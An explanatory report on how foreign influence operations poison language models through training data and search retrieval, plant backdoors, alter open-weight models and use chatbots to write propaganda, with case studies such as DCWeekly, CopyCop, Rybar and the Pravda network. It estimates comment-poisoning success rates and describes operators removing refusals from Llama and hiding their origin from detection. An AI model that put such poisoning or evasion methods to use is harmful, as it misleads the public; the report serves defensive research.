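# Language models as targets and carriers of foreign influence operations

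## How can a language model be the target or the carrier of an influence operation?

An influence operation is a coordinated effort, often by people who hide their role, to shape what others believe or decide. This report covers foreign operations, in which a government or its contractor tries to shift opinion in another country. Forged letters, front organisations and bribed newspapers served this purpose long before computers did. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have added new ways to do this. An operator can use a model to write propaganda. A model can also take in propaganda from the web and repeat it in different words to someone who asked a question and never saw the source.

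### Operations, advocacy and error

Governments routinely argue their case to foreign publics, mostly in the open. The Australian Department of Home Affairs considers this a normal part of international relations as long as it is "open, transparent and lawful", and reserves the word "interference" for covert, deceptive or threatening acts on behalf of a foreign power that harm Australia's interests. An embassy that publishes its government's view of a border dispute under its own name is therefore doing nothing unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also includes concealment in its definition, describing covert operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them".

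The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference for a pattern of behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and also "mostly non-illegal". This definition rightly does not require the content to be false. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed had built a sham research institute, which published a good deal of real scholarship on its website but deceived readers about who was publishing it and why. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

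Chatbots also produce falsehoods without foreign interference. Google's AI summaries once recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza and eating at least one small rock a day, as the BBC reporter Thomas Germain recalled in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast interview. A false answer on a political subject may also arise without an influence operation, so anyone who alleges one has to show where the claim came from and that somebody put it there on purpose.

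### How a chatbot produces an answer

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers start building an AI system by collecting text and cleaning it, which removes duplicates and much harmful material. Most of the text comes from the web, and a great deal of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3, an openly published training set, and 100 per cent in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

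Pretraining is the next stage and the largest. The model predicts text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, whenever the prediction is off. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant through further training on instructions, example answers and ratings. Sometimes a developer does continued pretraining, which means pretraining an existing model further on new text, for example to add a language.

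A model's weights stay fixed after training, so developers connect it to a search engine or a database to give it access to recent information. When a user asks a question, the system runs a search and copies passages from the results into the model's input, a step called retrieval. The model then composes an answer from those passages and what it learned in training. A page published this morning can affect an answer this afternoon through retrieval, whereas it would take months to do so through training and would have to get past the developer's filters.

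### Four routes for one false claim

Suppose that Tolvane, a fictional village, lies near a disputed border. The government on the other side wants people to believe that the villagers voted in 1991 to join its country, but they held no such vote. Hardly anyone outside the district has written about Tolvane, so the village is a data void, which is a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, leaving other sources to dominate the search results.

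The slowest route is through training data. The government's contractor puts the story of the vote on as many web pages as possible and waits for crawlers to collect it. Placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour is called data poisoning, and it requires no access to the developer. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under someone else's article would end up in a training set, assuming an attacker with only an ordinary user's access to the web and software that posts comments automatically. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comment sections. The tools that turn web pages into plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of about 0.13 per cent, or roughly one in 750 attempts.

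That rate is poor for a person posting by hand but tolerable for a bot. Across all of Common Crawl, it is enough to affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. The estimate is limited because Graf and colleagues simulated the posting, to avoid harming real sites, and tested only one set of filters. Commercial developers may use stricter ones.

A poisoner may aim for belief manipulation or a backdoor. Belief manipulation makes a model favour a claim in ordinary answers, so that a student who asks about Tolvane hears about the vote. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly grew with the size of the model or of its training set.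 This result may not carry over to belief manipulation, which has to work without a trigger because the student will never type one.

Whatever enters a model's weights stays there for as long as people use the model, though later training may weaken it, and the same pages can also enter the next model's training data. Developers can more easily filter the text before a training run than repair a finished model, which Graf and colleagues warn may mean training it again from scratch.

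Retrieval poisoning is much quicker. The contractor publishes pages that a chatbot's search will find and use, without changing the model itself. This takes a website and some luck with the search ranking. Germain claimed on his personal site that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. A Business Insider reporter then tried to replace him as champion with a page about a later contest, but failed. Germain guesses that this was because his claim had by then also appeared in a few blog posts and in a BBC article that repeated it while calling it untrue. If he is right, whoever fills a data void first has an advantage, and even a debunking can add to it.

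A planted page affects a chatbot's answers only while it ranks well in search and the chatbot treats it as usable, which may not be long. For *Taming the Machines*, Andreyeva asked four chatbots in November 2025 about a fabricated story that investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of a friend of Ukraine's president. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, confirmed the story and cited pro-Kremlin sites. A week later it described the story as an unverified rumour. Undoing this kind of poisoning doesn't require retraining the model. A search company can demote the site, a chatbot developer can block it, or somebody can publish a decent page on the subject.

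Some operators may be trying to use both routes at once. LLM grooming means publishing propaganda in bulk so that models absorb it in training or find it in search. The usual example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with very few human readers.

In the third route, the actor controls the model and does not need to smuggle anything into it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that a developer can choose training data that defends a particular opinion, and gives the Chinese model DeepSeek as an example. A government can require a developer to do this. Outsiders can also use this route, because anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. The contractor could train such a model to affirm the Tolvane vote and offer it free of charge under a new name. The most likely users would be people who need a localised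 model, one built or adapted for the language and institutions of one country or region, and who cannot afford to build one from scratch. The influence lasts as long as they keep the model. They can replace it or train it further, but nobody can recall the copies that others have already downloaded.

On the fourth route, the contractor uses the model only as a writing tool and does not change it. The contractor needs only an account to request two hundred posts, in six languages, by imaginary residents of Tolvane. The operators whom OpenAI caught wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Because OpenAI does not serve Russia, they connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI banned the accounts. A ban prevents an account from generating more posts, but those already published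 stay online until the platforms remove them.

It also has no effect on a model running on the operator's own computer. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examines this case and finds small models well suited to actors who care more about deniability and persistence than about the best prose. The artificial personas in its tests kept a very consistent style, which helps a long campaign but may also make it easier to detect. Using AI as a tool is already routine. The EEAS detected 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025, and one in four involved the use of AI to produce or distribute content. Such posts are web text like any other, so an operation that begins on the fourth route can continue on the first two.

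### Influence without an attacker

The model could repeat the same false account of the Tolvane vote without a contractor, even if the ministry and the newspapers never considered language models. In this version, newspapers across the border follow a ministry's instructions, and for thirty years they have told the story to readers at home on the anniversary of the vote. Historians who know it is false cannot publish there. The newspapers are free online, so a developer on another continent collects them along with everything else, and the model repeats the story.

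Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, use the term state-coordinated media for news text that a government has scripted or curated, whoever publishes it. They consider its effect on models conceptually similar to data poisoning, except that it does not require intent. Censorship removes text rather than adding it, which is one reason the developers of *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a model for European languages, filtered Russian-language web pages by topic. They argue that when the law suppresses other views on a subject, one-sided text is not evidence of what the society thinks.

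Closing accounts and blocking domains can disrupt a poisoning campaign, but a developer can't do the same to a controlled press without discarding a country's newspapers, which in some smaller languages are a substantial part of all the text there is. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, add that state outlets are usually free, publish a lot and work in many languages, which makes them well suited to search results as well as training sets. Waight and colleagues believe that state media's influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional, but worry that governments will now see a reason to pursue it deliberately.

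### From publication to belief

For the Tolvane story to do harm through a chatbot, five things have to happen in order: somebody publishes the text, it reaches the model through training or retrieval, it changes the model's answer, a user receives that answer, and the user comes to believe something different. A controlled or altered model enters this sequence at the third step, and posts written with a model can go straight to human readers. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, and the sequence sometimes stops partway.

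Text published on the web can fail to reach a model. Graf and colleagues examined automated web advertising as another way to put poisoned text on other people's pages. They found that the text of the advertisements, which every human visitor could have read, never appeared in the plain text extracted from crawlers' data.

Text in a model's training data can also barely alter its answers. In another experiment by Graf and colleagues, 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model they trained, with 1.3 billion parameters, then preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of test pairs, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Post-training removed most of the effect, bringing the figures to 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. Commercial chatbots are far larger and go through much more post-training, so the experiment is weak evidence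 of how much would survive in one of them. It does show that the presence of propaganda in a training set doesn't prove that a chatbot repeats it.

Auditors who test the answers themselves report a repetition rate, the share of answers that repeat a false or contested claim. Studies would differ on whether to count ChatGPT's reply to Andreyeva that there were indeed reports of such jewels, that the investigation was continuing and that experts had doubts.

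An altered answer matters only if somebody asks the question. Germain also got Google to name the country's best hula-hooping traffic officers, a subject few people ask about. Operators have trouble finding an audience even when they post directly to people. Typical social media posts in the Russian campaign drew few views, and OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" in a Chinese-origin campaign that sought to exploit American worries about data centres. The equivalent figures for chatbot answers are in the companies' own logs.

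The last step in an influence operation, changing what people believe, is the hardest to observe. If a model generates the false claim that people in Tolvane voted to leave the country, a woman who has lived there since 1980 will laugh at it. A student abroad who has no other information about the vote may believe the claim, or forget it by the evening. To find out whether the claim changes beliefs, researchers have to question people before and after they read the model's answer, and compare them with others who never read it.

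## What have influence operators been caught doing with language models?

Most of the operators investigators have caught were using language models for routine writing. They rewrote news articles, translated, drafted comments in bulk and polished reports to their bosses. The evidence comes partly from AI companies, which can read what their customers type, and partly from operators who carelessly publish a model's stray remarks along with its text. In one case, it came from a contractor's leaked internal files.

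### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements. It studied DCWeekly, a site that adopted AI partway through its life and posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and an off-the-shelf page design. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site as part of a Russian influence operation, which published fabricated stories there first so that they would seem to come from a respectable source. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Most of the site's content was filler meant to make it look like a newspaper.

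At first the operators copied their filler from other outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's. On 20 September 2023 they began using a model to rewrite articles instead, many of them from Fox News. They didn't always check the result. One article included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and another included a note that it favoured Republicans and Trump. Other leftover text shows that a model also scored articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which ones to use.

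Wack and colleagues compared the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months before. To avoid overstating the effect, they excluded the two months just before the switch, when output had fallen.

The subjects also seem to have become more varied. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that describes each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of the mixture, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and grows as the article spreads over more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it measures how mixed a typical article is, not how many subjects a site covers. Better evidence is that the operators began to draw on mainstream American outlets and on Russian state media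 in translation, sources that copying alone could not have turned into slanted English.

To test persuasiveness, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten copied articles published before the switch to GPT-3 and ten published after it. They rated their agreement with the article's main claim from 1 to 5. Both sets raised agreement well above the baseline. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Practised partisan writers had produced the copied articles, so performing about as well was a decent result for GPT-3, which is far weaker than the models operators can use now.

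The study covers a single site, and Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed something else in September 2023. The survey showed the articles to paid participants, so it doesn't measure how many people would have found DCWeekly on their own.

### From a company's model to the operator's own server

More sites of this kind appeared after the exposure. The security company Recorded Future calls the network behind them CopyCop and describes it in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The network set up at least 300 websites in 2025 by mid-September, including 141 that posed as French media outlets. Recorded Future considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It bases this attribution on shared servers and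 registration details, and on links between Dougan and the GRU that The Washington Post and the US Treasury established.

CopyCop's sites mostly publish only rewritten news until the network needs somewhere to publish a fabrication. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media.

In January 2025 Dougan complained at a round table in Moscow that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He said he had asked TASS, the state news agency, for articles to retrain Western models on. Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop was probably running an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, on its own servers. Outsiders make such versions by altering a model so that it stops refusing requests. Frames from a television interview with Dougan show a script for Ollama, a program that runs models locally,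 and stray text on one site includes a knowledge cutoff close to Llama's. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers.

Relying on open-weight models has drawbacks for CopyCop. The models it most likely uses are small, with 8 billion parameters, and the alterations that stop a model refusing requests can also make it worse at following instructions. CopyCop's sites have published model output requesting clarification from the operator. A better open-weight model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

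### Russian operators on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Users linked to Rybar wrote prompts in Russian asking for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of the posts appeared under Rybar's name, and others on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to it. OpenAI linked those accounts to Rybar by finding the generated text, word for word, in their posts.

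One user also gave ChatGPT business documents. One offered unnamed clients social media account management, a bilingual "investigative journalism" site about Africa and paid articles in French-language media. Another proposed an election interference team, apparently for Africa, with local agents and large events. Other prompts concerned an information campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo, the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals, so they may have been only sales pitches.

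Another user, probably also in Russia, did get articles into the African press. Following a lead from Meta, OpenAI found an account used to write long commentaries praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, Britain and the United States. African news websites ran many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. Norwegian research records contain no such person, and his portrait also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The user sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. Somebody had deleted them from one article on a Ghanaian site, leaving garbled sentences.

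The operators of the International Burke Institute, the sham research institute that OpenAI exposed in August, made less use of ChatGPT. They used it for posts promoting the institute on five platforms, some written as if by ordinary readers, and for the logos of a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. They did not use it for the copied articles on the institute's website.

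The institute's main product was a "sovereignty index", which ranked countries and presented Russia favourably. It was accompanied by polemics against France, Germany and the European Union. A reader who would discount such a ranking from a Russian ministry might take it more seriously from an institute in Israel that listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) looked into that list for Fortune in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the site presented as an expert, had no connection with the institute, and two others on the list had died before it existed. The institute insists that it is legitimate and argues that other people's use of its publications doesn't prove cooperation. A few people in Israel seem to have represented it at conferences,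 and OpenAI doesn't know how they relate to the operators in Russia. There is good evidence that people in Russia promoted the institute while hiding their location, but much less evidence about who controls it.

### Chinese police and contractors

In October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was soon to be Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

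This user's reports also described a much larger effort, a good part of it aimed at silencing Chinese dissidents. Operators filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts closed and spread a fake obituary of a living dissident. One province had 300 operators and had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, on its own machines. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3 per cent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could confirm only some of this, but it found the hashtag from the Takaichi campaign on several platforms, attached to cartoons and to YouTube videos with single-digit views.

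OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups, both of which prompted in simplified Chinese. Members of one group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips about data centres pushing up household electricity bills, and posted them on X next to links to genuine news reports. They also used ChatGPT to write code for automating logins and to polish an internal report on keeping fake Facebook accounts alive.

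The other group produced comments and cartoons against American tariffs, with instructions to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The prompts used a lot of police vocabulary, but OpenAI could not establish who employed the users. OpenAI also connected their posts to a set of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been breached.

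OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it depends on data centres and one of the networks attacked it by name. It would benefit if the public saw opposition to data centres as foreign-made. Its findings don't support that view, since the operators exploited worries that Americans already had.

The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, set out a method for profiling people from social media data and using DeepSeek to run fake personas tailored to each target. The documents also list dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress. GoLaxy denied the allegations to The New York Times, while pages about its government relationships disappeared from its website. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body,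 creates commercial firms like GoLaxy, which then sell their technology to state institutions. A colleague sent Goldstein a link to the 399 pages of internal documents in April 2025.

Writers disagree about how much of this was in operation. Goldstein and Benson wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy was already conducting such operations. Ohlberg (2026) is more cautious in *Outsourcing Influence*, noting that researchers who examined the fake accounts in the files found them at an early stage of development, and that fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing. Most products in this industry still help human commenters work faster. Ohlberg's reading fits the evidence better, because a company that sells propaganda systems has an incentive to exaggerate what they can do. Similarly, a dossier on a member of Congress is evidence that GoLaxy collected data on Americans,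 but not that a persona ever approached one.

### Cheaper text, same search for an audience

Before language models, publishing in large volumes required a large staff. At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* reports that CopyCop was publishing over 19,000 articles a month in 2024. The two figures are not quite comparable, because rewriting a news story is easier than inventing a believable American and maintaining that persona for a year. CopyCop also invents people in bulk, though less carefully. Recorded Future (2024) counted more than 1,000 invented author profiles on 120 of its sites.

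Language models also let operators write in more languages, which may matter more. CopyCop added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili in 2025. Ohlberg points out that Chinese firms are short of staff who write foreign languages well, and that AI eases the shortage.

Models also remove the language mistakes that used to give foreigners away. The Burke Institute's operators relied on ChatGPT for this but took less care with text from other sources. An article on their website called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", using a Russian word for traffic light, where a German would have written "Ampel". One of their Telegram channels, supposedly American, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". But models also leave traces of their own, as DCWeekly's operators found.

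Better and cheaper text has not brought influence operators more readers. The Rybar case comes close to a controlled test of this. ChatGPT wrote seven posts in response to one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

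Investigators often grade reach on the Breakout Scale, a Brookings Institution measure that runs from 1, for activity confined to one platform, to 6.

| Operation | Reach | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and tariffs (China) | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
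| Rybar (Russia) | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers; no pickup by mainstream news | High 3 |
| "Manuel Godsin" (Russia) | Articles on African news sites; at most about 3,000 followers per Facebook page | Low 4 |
| CopyCop (Russia) | Stories that regularly spread across several platforms | 3 to 4, with a precedent for 5 |

OpenAI graded the first four operations and Recorded Future graded the last, so small differences between the grades mean little. Still, the operations with higher grades used audiences that others had built. Godsin's articles reached the readers of established news sites, and CopyCop relies on pro-Russian influencers to spread its stories.

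### Blind spots and bans

An AI company sees only what happens on its own service. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI saw the request for a plan and the later progress report, but nothing in between. The writer behind Manuel Godsin also used Google's Gemini for images, and *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* (Moure and Strauss, 2025) mentions misinformation campaigns run through Anthropic's Claude. When operators run a model themselves, no company has a record of their prompts, and investigators depend on a leak or a mistake. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless operators and users of American chatbots, and they cannot show what share of propaganda comes from AI.

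Engagement figures are also a poor guide to harm. By the user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days, along with their posts, before outsiders could measure engagement. A campaign to frighten a dissident only has to reach that dissident. The Burke Institute may have been building credibility for later use, and some propaganda, such as the Pravda network's, may have more effect through the machines that collect it than through its few human readers. Low view counts therefore can't prove that the operations failed, though none of this is evidence that they worked. Operators' claims of success in reports to their superiors deserve at least as much suspicion as low view counts.

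A ban does little to stop a determined operator, who can switch to another model. The investigation around it can do more damage, because the company knows the exact words its model produced and can search for the accounts that posted them. OpenAI's investigation of a few AI-generated social media posts led to the Burke Institute. In the Godsin case, the lead came from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages that carried the user's posts. Operators who run their own models don't face this kind of search.

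Exposure does not necessarily shut an operation down. The Burke Institute's website was still online two days after OpenAI published its findings. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that the institute had made one correction, replacing a food scientist's name on an article about migration with the name of one of the article's real authors.

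## Has propaganda been written for machines, and does it reach training sets?

Researchers who think propagandists now write for machines usually cite the Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat. Its websites copy pro-Russian material and republish it in dozens of languages, but they have very few readers. Tens of thousands of the network's pages are in Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use to make many training sets. Nobody has shown that a model learned anything from these pages, and the evidence that the operators wanted models to learn from them is weaker than the publicity about the network suggests.

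### From town news to war news

VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. Its *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites that share digital infrastructure. The oldest group has 147 sites, registered from 2013 onward, with Russian and Ukrainian place names in their addresses. They report mostly on sport, festivals and local institutions. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in and around Ukraine, which covered the fighting and stirred up resentment against the Ukrainian authorities. In June 2023 they launched five more, with "pravda", the Russian word for truth, in the address. These published in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English for readers in Western countries that supported Ukraine.

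The sites do no reporting of their own. Software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translates them where necessary and publishes them around the clock. The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in their first three months. Nobody seems to have checked the translations. One French article called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "the Column". In November 2023 the five sites averaged about 31,000 visits each, and the French one had only 10,700.

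VIGINUM attributed the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had worked for a firm that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government. The European Union sanctioned both the company and Shevchenko in 2025, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

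The network kept growing after it was exposed. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that the network had expanded into more countries and languages across Europe, Africa and Asia during 2024. By early 2025 it also had sites devoted to NATO, Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron. Counts of its sites vary because the operators keep changing the addresses, and several addresses can lead to the same site. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, counted 182 addresses but only 97 distinct sites.

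The figure most often quoted for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an extrapolation from a sample taken in early 2025. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the figure in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) and credited the American Sunlight Project. For the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), researchers picked ten sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours in January or early February 2025, and scaled the average up to the whole network and a full year.

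This is a weak basis for an annual total. The Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The American Sunlight Project thinks its estimate is too low, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. One of these, the site aimed at the United States, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. By contrast, the website Pulse-Z reports an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or roughly 2.2 million for the year. According to the same estimate, output rose to as many as 23,000 articles a day in a later month.

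These totals also include copies. The American Sunlight Project found identical articles on the sites for North Korea and Syria, and a single story can appear in many translations, so the number of different stories must be much smaller than the number of pages. Developers routinely remove duplicates before training a model, but software that compares words doesn't recognize a translation as a duplicate.

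### What are the sites for?

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" in February 2025 to describe one possible motive for running such a network. It also suggested two others. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people, news sites and Wikipedia editors come across their material. They might also be relying on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily after seeing it several times, especially if it seems to come from different sources. The three motives are compatible, but the American Sunlight Project thought automated systems were the most likely audience.

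Its main argument was that the sites were nearly unusable. They had no search function, pictures overlapped text, and the home pages often stopped scrolling. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The state broadcaster RT has well-designed sites in several languages, so Russian propagandists evidently know how to attract readers when they want to.

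But we would also expect bad design from an operator who reuses a cheap template. VIGINUM found a nearly identical layout on the sites for Ukrainian towns, the first of which went up in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The American Sunlight Project dates the network's start to February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and considers the timing significant, but that date applies only to the Western sites. The operators were already copying news automatically before then, and the war is enough to explain why they turned to countries that were arming Ukraine.

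A better argument is that the operators had added English versions to most of the other sites by early 2025. Many training sets are mostly English, whereas a reader in Seoul gains little from a machine-translated English page about the war, so the English versions are hard to explain if the sites exist for local readers. They are easier to explain if the operators just want as many pages as possible in Google's results, since adding a language costs them almost nothing.

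DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) adds technical evidence. The English site has a sitemap, which lists its pages for crawlers, and a robots.txt file, which specifies where crawlers may go. Together they make it easy to copy the entire site quickly. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly" intended to shape the answers of language models. However, search engines use the same two files, and ordinary publishers provide them for that reason.

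There is direct evidence that the operators cared about search. In October 2023, VIGINUM searched Google for "leader palestine syndicate" and found the French Pravda site at the top of the results. The site did not appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine". Ranking highly for obscure queries used to bring in a few human readers. Now it also exposes pages to chatbots that search the web, so a sitemap is not evidence of which audience the operators had in mind.

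John Mark Dougan has come closest to admitting that propaganda is written for machines. At the January 2025 round table in Moscow, he said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard presents this as an outline of Pravda's strategy. But Dougan's own sites belong to CopyCop, and the only link between the two networks is that some Portal Kombat sites have republished CopyCop's material.

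Dougan also had something to sell. *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network*, by Gnida Project, describes the speech as almost a business pitch. Dougan claimed that more than 40 million people had read his websites, listed NewsGuard's "Disinformer of the Year" award among his achievements, and complained about his small budget. At the end, a representative of the broadcaster TV BRICS expressed interest in the technology. The speech is good evidence that by early 2025 somebody in this business was offering influence over AI as a product, but it does little to explain why a different company had launched a different set of websites two years earlier.

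Several other explanations don't involve language models. The network may be meant to keep some Russian outlets that the European Union has banned available, by republishing their articles under another name. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an Al Jazeera opinion piece by four researchers, mentions a theory that the network is a performance meant to impress Western observers with Russia's reach. If so, headlines about infected chatbots served that purpose.

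A client might also pay TigerWeb by the article, or judge it by the number of countries it covers. That would explain the site in Basque, which didn't seem to carry any news about the Basque Country. This is a guess, since no contract or invoice has come to light, but Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

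Alyukov and colleagues also argue that an operator trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything its sources publish, including stories that Western media have covered thoroughly. This counts against the idea that the operators choose subjects with chatbots' searches in mind, but they could still be trying to influence training data, for which copying everything would be a reasonable, if crude, method.

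The history suggests that the network's purpose changed. TigerWeb had a cheap way of producing local news sites, the war gave it a political use, and good search rankings were probably the aim when the Western sites opened. Since early 2025 the operators have been able to read in the Western press that their pages reach chatbots, and they very likely see this as a reason to carry on. DFRLab's "almost certainly" may be right about the network today, but the published evidence does not support that much confidence. Internal documents like those leaked from GoLaxy could settle the question.

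### What Common Crawl collected

Propaganda can end up in a training set whether or not its publisher intended it to. NewsGuard wrote that the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles were "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but a count of published articles can't establish that any were used in training. NewsGuard's audit, in which chatbots repeated false claims from the network a third of the time, can't establish it either, because a chatbot with web search may have found the claims online when answering.

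DFRLab looked for Pravda articles in Common Crawl, which releases a new collection of about 2 billion pages each month and has an index that anyone can search by web address. The whole archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 by November 2025. DFRLab suspects the number rose because Common Crawl's software had come to rate the site as more valuable. The site was growing even faster, so the crawler was still far from collecting everything on it.

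Even if all forty thousand pages had been in one monthly release of the archive, they would have made up only 0.002 per cent of that release. DFRLab argues that such a concentration of propaganda will nonetheless skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and more so in languages with less text. Pravda pages certainly make up more than 0.002 per cent of all pages about, say, Ukrainian laboratories, but DFRLab didn't measure that share, and its prediction is hard to assess without it.

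Meta and other developers filter text from Common Crawl before training on it, so an article in Common Crawl may not reach a training set. To find out what had got through, DFRLab ran a completion test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so DFRLab entered the opening sentence of a known article and compared the continuation with the original. A model trained without the article might guess the next few words, but it would not produce several sentences that match the original word for word. Chatbots are less suitable because their post-training hides this behaviour.

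A successful completion is therefore strong evidence that the model's training data contained the text. It doesn't prove that the text came from Common Crawl, since other sites may have carried copies. A failed completion proves much less, because models mostly memorise passages that occur many times in their training data, and an article may affect a model that cannot recite it. A model that can recite an article about secret laboratories may still tell a user who asks about them that the story is false.

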